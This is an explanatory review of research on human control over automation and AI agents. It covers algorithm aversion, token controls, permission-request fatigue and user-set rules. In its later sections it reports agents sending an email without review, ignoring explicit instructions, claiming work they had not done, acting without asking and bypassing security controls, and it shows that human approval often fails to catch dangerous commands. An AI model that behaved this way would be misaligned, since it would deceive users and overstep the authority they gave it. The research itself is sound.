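The partner in the quiz was a person, but Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) used computer algorithms in *The intrinsic value of choice*. Participants first tried to pick the better of two shapes for 120 rounds with feedback. The better shape won £10 in half of the rounds and avoided a £10 loss in the other half. The outcomes were in fact random, so everyone was right half of the time.

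Participants then made the same kind of choice without feedback, and could hand each choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they were shown. The researchers set the rate and fee so that handing over was the better option in exactly half of the rounds. They analysed the results of 50 people.

| Average result | Rounds with possible gains | Rounds with possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Choices handed to the algorithm | 29% | 29% |
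| Kept the choice when handing over was better | 47% | 48% |
| Handed over when keeping the choice was better | 5% | 5% |
| Price put on control | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| Price after allowing for people's view of their own accuracy | £2.50 | £3.53 |
| Expected money lost per choice | £0.71 | £0.68 |

The price of control is how much more than a guess an algorithm had to be worth before the average person was as likely to hand over the choice as to keep it. In the rounds with gains, a guess was worth £5 and people became indifferent only when the algorithm was worth £8.15, so the price of control was £3.15. They would therefore have refused a free algorithm with 80% accuracy about half the time. In practice, they lost much less than £3.15 per choice because many of the algorithms were either clearly worth using or clearly not.

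On average, participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time, which was slightly overconfident. Correcting for this lowers the estimated price of control, but most of it remains. Participants estimated quite accurately how often they had made the right decision about whether to hand over the choice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this to mean that people knew they were losing money and kept control anyway.

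The correction for overconfidence is less thorough than in the quiz. Participants estimated their overall accuracy once, at the end, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to hand it over. Someone who expected to be right 57% of the time overall might have felt sure about a particular pair and kept that choice out of confidence. This may partly explain why Owens and colleagues, who asked about every question separately, found a smaller price for control.

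What people pay for control probably also varies with the decision. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann likewise found that people value the right to decide for its own sake, but how much they valued it depended on the stakes, the risk and whether they faced gains or losses. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers one explanation for both the forecasting results and the price of control, which is that people want to be the author of the outcome. A small adjustment would satisfy that wish because it makes the final forecast partly theirs.

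### Token control

Forecasters who can adjust an algorithm's forecast by at most 2 percentiles can reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by only about a ninth, even if they always make the largest change in the right direction. A designer who wanted people to accept a machine might therefore give them a control that has almost no effect.

This compromise was fairly harmless in the forecasting experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the exact limit on their adjustments and made them type a sentence describing it. Participants accepted the arrangement knowing how little they could change, and earned more as a result.

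Gubaydullina and colleagues raise the possibility of giving users only the illusion of control, so that they accept the algorithm but cannot spoil its forecasts. They avoided deceiving the students in their experiment, and their results suggest that deception would have gained very little. Students who chose the adjustable algorithm earned €9.99 on average, compared with €10.00 for those who chose the one they could not change.

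A reasonable test of a control is whether people would still accept it if they knew exactly what it did. A stated limit of 2 percentiles on adjustments passes, while a dial connected to nothing almost certainly fails. Many real controls are harder to judge, such as a veto that works only if the operator reacts within two seconds.

False control is more dangerous in a cockpit or a control room than in a forecasting task, because operators plan around the controls they think they have. A 737 MAX pilot who counted on stopping MCAS by pulling back on the column would have lost critical time. Token control can also shift blame to the operator. After an accident, a company can ask why the operator didn't use the override, even if it was too weak or too slow to have prevented the accident.

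### From paid volunteers to trained operators

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers with no training in the task. A bad forecast cost them a few cents or dollars and harmed nobody else. Giving up control also saved them no work. In the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose the unchangeable model still had to enter 20 forecasts of their own, which didn't count, and the quiz participants took the quiz whichever bet they had made. A busy operator who could hand over a tiring job might be much more willing to give up control.

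Professionals, not just volunteers, neglect algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms for clinical predictions, and a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight. A wish for control is only one possible reason for this neglect.

Professionals may also have better reasons to adjust a forecast. A forecaster who has information the algorithm lacks, such as news that a large customer has just gone bankrupt, may need to make a large adjustment. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions case studies in which managers spotted and corrected poor statistical forecasts. It also cites research in which people did not always choose the best forecasting model but were often good at avoiding the worst ones, which is much of an operator's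 job.

The finding that small adjustments are enough should not be applied to emergencies. The forecasting experiments reward a low average error over 10 or 20 cases, and a tight limit on adjustments helps because it prevents large human mistakes. Safety often depends on one rare case in which the machine is badly wrong, perhaps because a sensor has failed. A tight limit then prevents the large correction that would save an aircraft. The results apply better to routine work, such as adjusting a planned route or a production forecast.

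It is also hard to tell from these experiments how much more people would pay for control if they were answerable for accidents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value a choice more when they want to be personally responsible for the outcome, and less when they don't, but a pilot is responsible either way. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses a theoretical model in which workers see an algorithm's forecast before making their own, and concludes that workers concerned with their reputation never use the algorithm fully efficiently. If that holds outside the model, judging operators on their individual decisions could make them override good automation more often.

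Dietvorst and colleagues wrote in 2016 that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative, but in 2025 Bohlen and colleagues again recruited paid volunteers online.

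## People who hand everyday and office work to AI agents

People who use AI agents usually have no more training than the volunteers in the forecasting experiments, but the agent acts on their own email, files and money. Researchers have asked many of them what they want from an agent, but have less evidence of what they do while one is working for them. That evidence comes largely from programmers, who adopted agents early.

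### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 scenarios in total. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area of life | Average share wanted (0 to 4) |
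|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

In most cases, people wanted to hand over part of the task. They wanted to hand over all of it in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were more divided on personal finance than one would expect from its average, with 17% wanting to hand over everything and 19% nothing.

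Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they were happy for the AI to lead, had already used AI for the same task or expected to save money. Worries about privacy made no difference once the analysis allowed for these factors.

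People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, like the plant operators who switched to manual control on the night shift. But someone at the top of the worry scale would want only about 0.3 points less automation than someone at the bottom.

Participants who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In 66% of the 2,156 usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration, and in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. These figures include the 26% of answers in which they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this common preference bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work while the person stays involved or makes the final decision.

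The answers are better evidence that people want to be involved than that they want to make the final decision. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide. More people may have taken that right for granted, since the question was about how the AI should work and did not mention approval.

Wheeler and colleagues cite a study of paid work, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which Shao, Zope and colleagues examined 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with an agent. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

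That gap doesn't show the workers were wrong. The experts judged what the technology required, while a worker may want to stay involved because they enjoy the task, fear for their job or have to answer for the result. Workers may also know about difficulties an outside expert would miss.

Both surveys record what people said they wanted, and most of the scenarios in the first were hypothetical for the people rating them. The developers of the helicopter associates had noticed that users' ideas often changed after they had used a real system for a fairly short time.

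### Students who wanted to see the email first

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account, and gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent would ask first |
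|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to hand in for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them. Most thought the email itself was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that a person accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

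One student told the agent to send the email once it was written, and the agent did, but the student still thought it should have stopped for a review. The student seems to have assumed that telling the agent to send the email didn't mean approving whatever it said. A human assistant might have guessed this, but Miller had warned that machines lack this kind of shared background.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students objected because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, and that high stakes alone would not have made them object. Handing in the wrong file could hurt a student more than sending a clumsy email, yet few wanted the agent to ask first in the file task. However, the agent only named a file in that task, and the student still had to hand it in. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so a poorer result may explain part of the drop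 in trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the ratings.

In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. One complained only that it hadn't mentioned the file, so a notice might have been enough. For the email, 18 of the 20 wanted a preview.

These ratings come from people who used a real agent, so they are better evidence than answers about imagined agents. But the students couldn't choose between an agent that asked and one that didn't, so the study cannot show whether they would have read the previews they wanted.

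Pochampally and colleagues also cite *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (2024), in which Adam, Lins and colleagues compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the system. People felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, while delegation started by the system could provoke resistance. The army aviators likewise trusted voluntary handovers more.

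With an agent, it is harder to tell who started each action. The students started each task, but the agent decided to save the schedule as a file. A user who voluntarily hands over one task can therefore set off many actions they never considered.

### What goes wrong after people delegate

Microsoft researchers and a colleague looked for such surprises on a much larger scale in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find cases in which an agent had handled a job in a way the user did not expect. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

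The most common complaint, at 15% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were that it ignored an explicit instruction (13%), that it departed from the expected course of work (12%) and that it reported work it had not done (10%).

Users complained 276 times that an agent had taken a serious step without asking, and 81 times that it had asked when it should have gone ahead. Agents may ask too rarely, but people may also seldom post about needless questions. Mittal and colleagues warn that the posts do not show how often each failure happens.

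They then recruited 73 experienced users and showed each of them scenarios based on five types of failure. The types that participants considered most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between the two rankings. Participants rated bypassing a security control the most serious.

Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. One participant threw away an agent's changes and redid the repair by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious.

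People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent was allowed to do, while those who had experienced one more often suggested giving clearer instructions or checking the work. The experienced group may have learned what helps in practice, or restrictions may be more trouble than they seem. The study could not include people who had given up on agents after a bad experience, so it probably makes users look more forgiving than they are.

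### Changing the plan or joining in the work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used an experiment with 248 people to test how users' involvement in planning and execution affected their trust in an AI agent and how well they and the agent performed together. The six everyday tasks carried different levels of risk and included booking a flight and making a credit card payment. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

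The agent worked well when its plan was good and users took part in carrying it out where necessary. But when a plan only looked plausible, users easily misjudged how far to trust the agent. Being able to change a plan helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it, as with the drone route through an unmapped radio mast.

Having final approval did not always protect people's intentions either. In an experiment with 360 people, Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied an assistant that acted on its earlier impression of the user instead of the current instruction. Of the people given a letter that suspended an arrangement they had asked to cancel, 75% sent it. Many of them may have decided that suspension was enough. But 11 of the senders, all of whom had full power to reject the letter, still gave cancellation as their final intention.

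### How people answer requests for permission

Many agents ask for approval before they run a command, change a file or connect to an outside service. At that point the user has the same authority as an operator at level 5 of Sheridan's scale, because the agent cannot act without approval.

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. These high rates don't by themselves show that people are careless. If one request in 500 were dangerous, a user who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.8%.

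In an experiment Anthropic reports, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

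The decline fits the older finding that attention fades when people watch a display on which little happens. It may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked through them fastest. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic had a reason to show that human approval works badly, because it was replacing most requests with an automated check when it published the results. Even so, the test setting alone can't easily explain such a low refusal rate.

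Programmers describe themselves as more careful than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The figures cannot measure self-deception, because these people were not the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but they are a reason to be wary of what users say about their own vigilance.

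Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking about seven types of action, such as deleting data or reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

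Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported approving less carefully than others for six of the seven types.

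### Why people stop reading

The requests come too often. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing them defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another called the reading exhausting.

Approval requests also give people little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the request lacked the information the user needed to decide.

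Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. People made these choices in their own work, but stopping the interruptions doesn't show that they no longer care who is in charge. Some practitioners in the interviews gave blanket approval while keeping passwords and certain commands off limits.

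Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan is closer to the level at which people think about their work, and rejecting it early can save a lot of wasted effort. Some rejections are probably just requests for small changes. If people give plans more thought than single commands, designers could put the important decisions in the plan, as the Playbook did.

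Supervising agents offsets some of the work they save. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities, such as understanding code they had not written, very or extremely demanding. Half of all the developers reported both. In addition, 51% sometimes chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Bainbridge had also warned that operators lose skills they don't use.

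### Rules that people set in advance

People who are too busy to judge each request could decide beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip and purchases. Seven went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

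One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to them. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Average result | Person approves everything | Model screens first | Person sets rules |
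|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who approved everything spent about 8 seconds on each action, close to the 9 seconds assumed for the operator of several unmanned vehicles. Those who set rules received fewer requests but did not save a reliable amount of time. They also let through more actions that the task did not require than the people who approved everything, and this difference was statistically reliable. They let through more than the people with a screening model too, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

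The rules offered little protection because people mostly did not decide in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". When the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

Part of that gap arises because people who had set "never" for a category received no requests about it, so those who did receive them were probably more permissive to begin with. This cannot explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall, even counting those blocked by "never" rules. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

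Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, and none of their ratings differed reliably between the designs, even though the group with rules blocked the fewest unneeded actions.

The approvals also may not all have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed it, probably because they thought it useful. Letting the agent read private messages was more clearly a mistake. About 35% of that group allowed it, compared with 74% of the people who were asked because of their own rule. However, the day was simulated and lasted about 11 minutes including the questionnaires, so nobody faced real consequences. Some of the people who set rules also joined after random assignment had ended.

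Researchers had suggested advance rules as one remedy for overloaded operators. A crew that sets the conditions for automation before a mission has a plan for the mission and has trained for it. Yan's participants had to make rules for whole categories of action without knowing what would come up, so "ask" was a reasonable answer, but it gave the decision back to a busy person later. People seldom used "never" rules, which are prohibitions, one of Miller's five kinds of instruction, even though these would have spared them the decision.

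### How an agent differs from a cockpit

Pilots learn their automation before they depend on it. For example, the eight who tested the helicopter associate first trained for two weeks. Users of AI agents mostly learn by using them, and may overestimate how well they understand them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of the software professionals said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. People who use an agent to plan a holiday presumably know less about how it works.

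Airlines also tell their crews how to use automation, while many users of agents decide for themselves. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave an agent in eleven activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2%, so two people may supervise the same agent on the same job differently. The activities were all part of software development, which may be why they mattered less than the areas of life in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues.

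Mittal and colleagues point out that older automation follows predefined workflows with a fixed set of possible actions, while an AI agent has to interpret vague instructions in ordinary language. Someone who asks an agent to fix code also leaves it to decide what counts as fixed, which files to change and what to report. Degani and Heymann's check of an autopilot relied on a list of its states and rules. Nobody can write a comparable list for an agent that may use any program on a computer, so its users have to deal with surprises that designers couldn't have found with this method.

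Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's automation before airlines may use it, and pilots need a licence, but anyone can use an AI agent without a licence, and generally no authority has approved it for the particular tasks they give it. A company can also change how much say users have through a software update. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans with the automated check instead of individual requests for approval. Users who had chosen a setting themselves kept it unless they agreed to change. The agent gained authority for those who had simply accepted the default, though they could switch back.

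Agents can also work for hours while nobody is watching, whereas a pilot using autopilot is still in the cockpit. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning. If an agent needed permission at eleven at night, it would have to wait until someone woke up, so the engineers can't approve each step and also have the agent work all night.

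People who hand work to an agent can still set limits beforehand and check the result afterwards, but checking it well may be hard. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce, and 41% said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. A review the next morning also comes too late for some actions, such as an email the agent sent overnight, though an engineer can still reject code that nobody has used yet.
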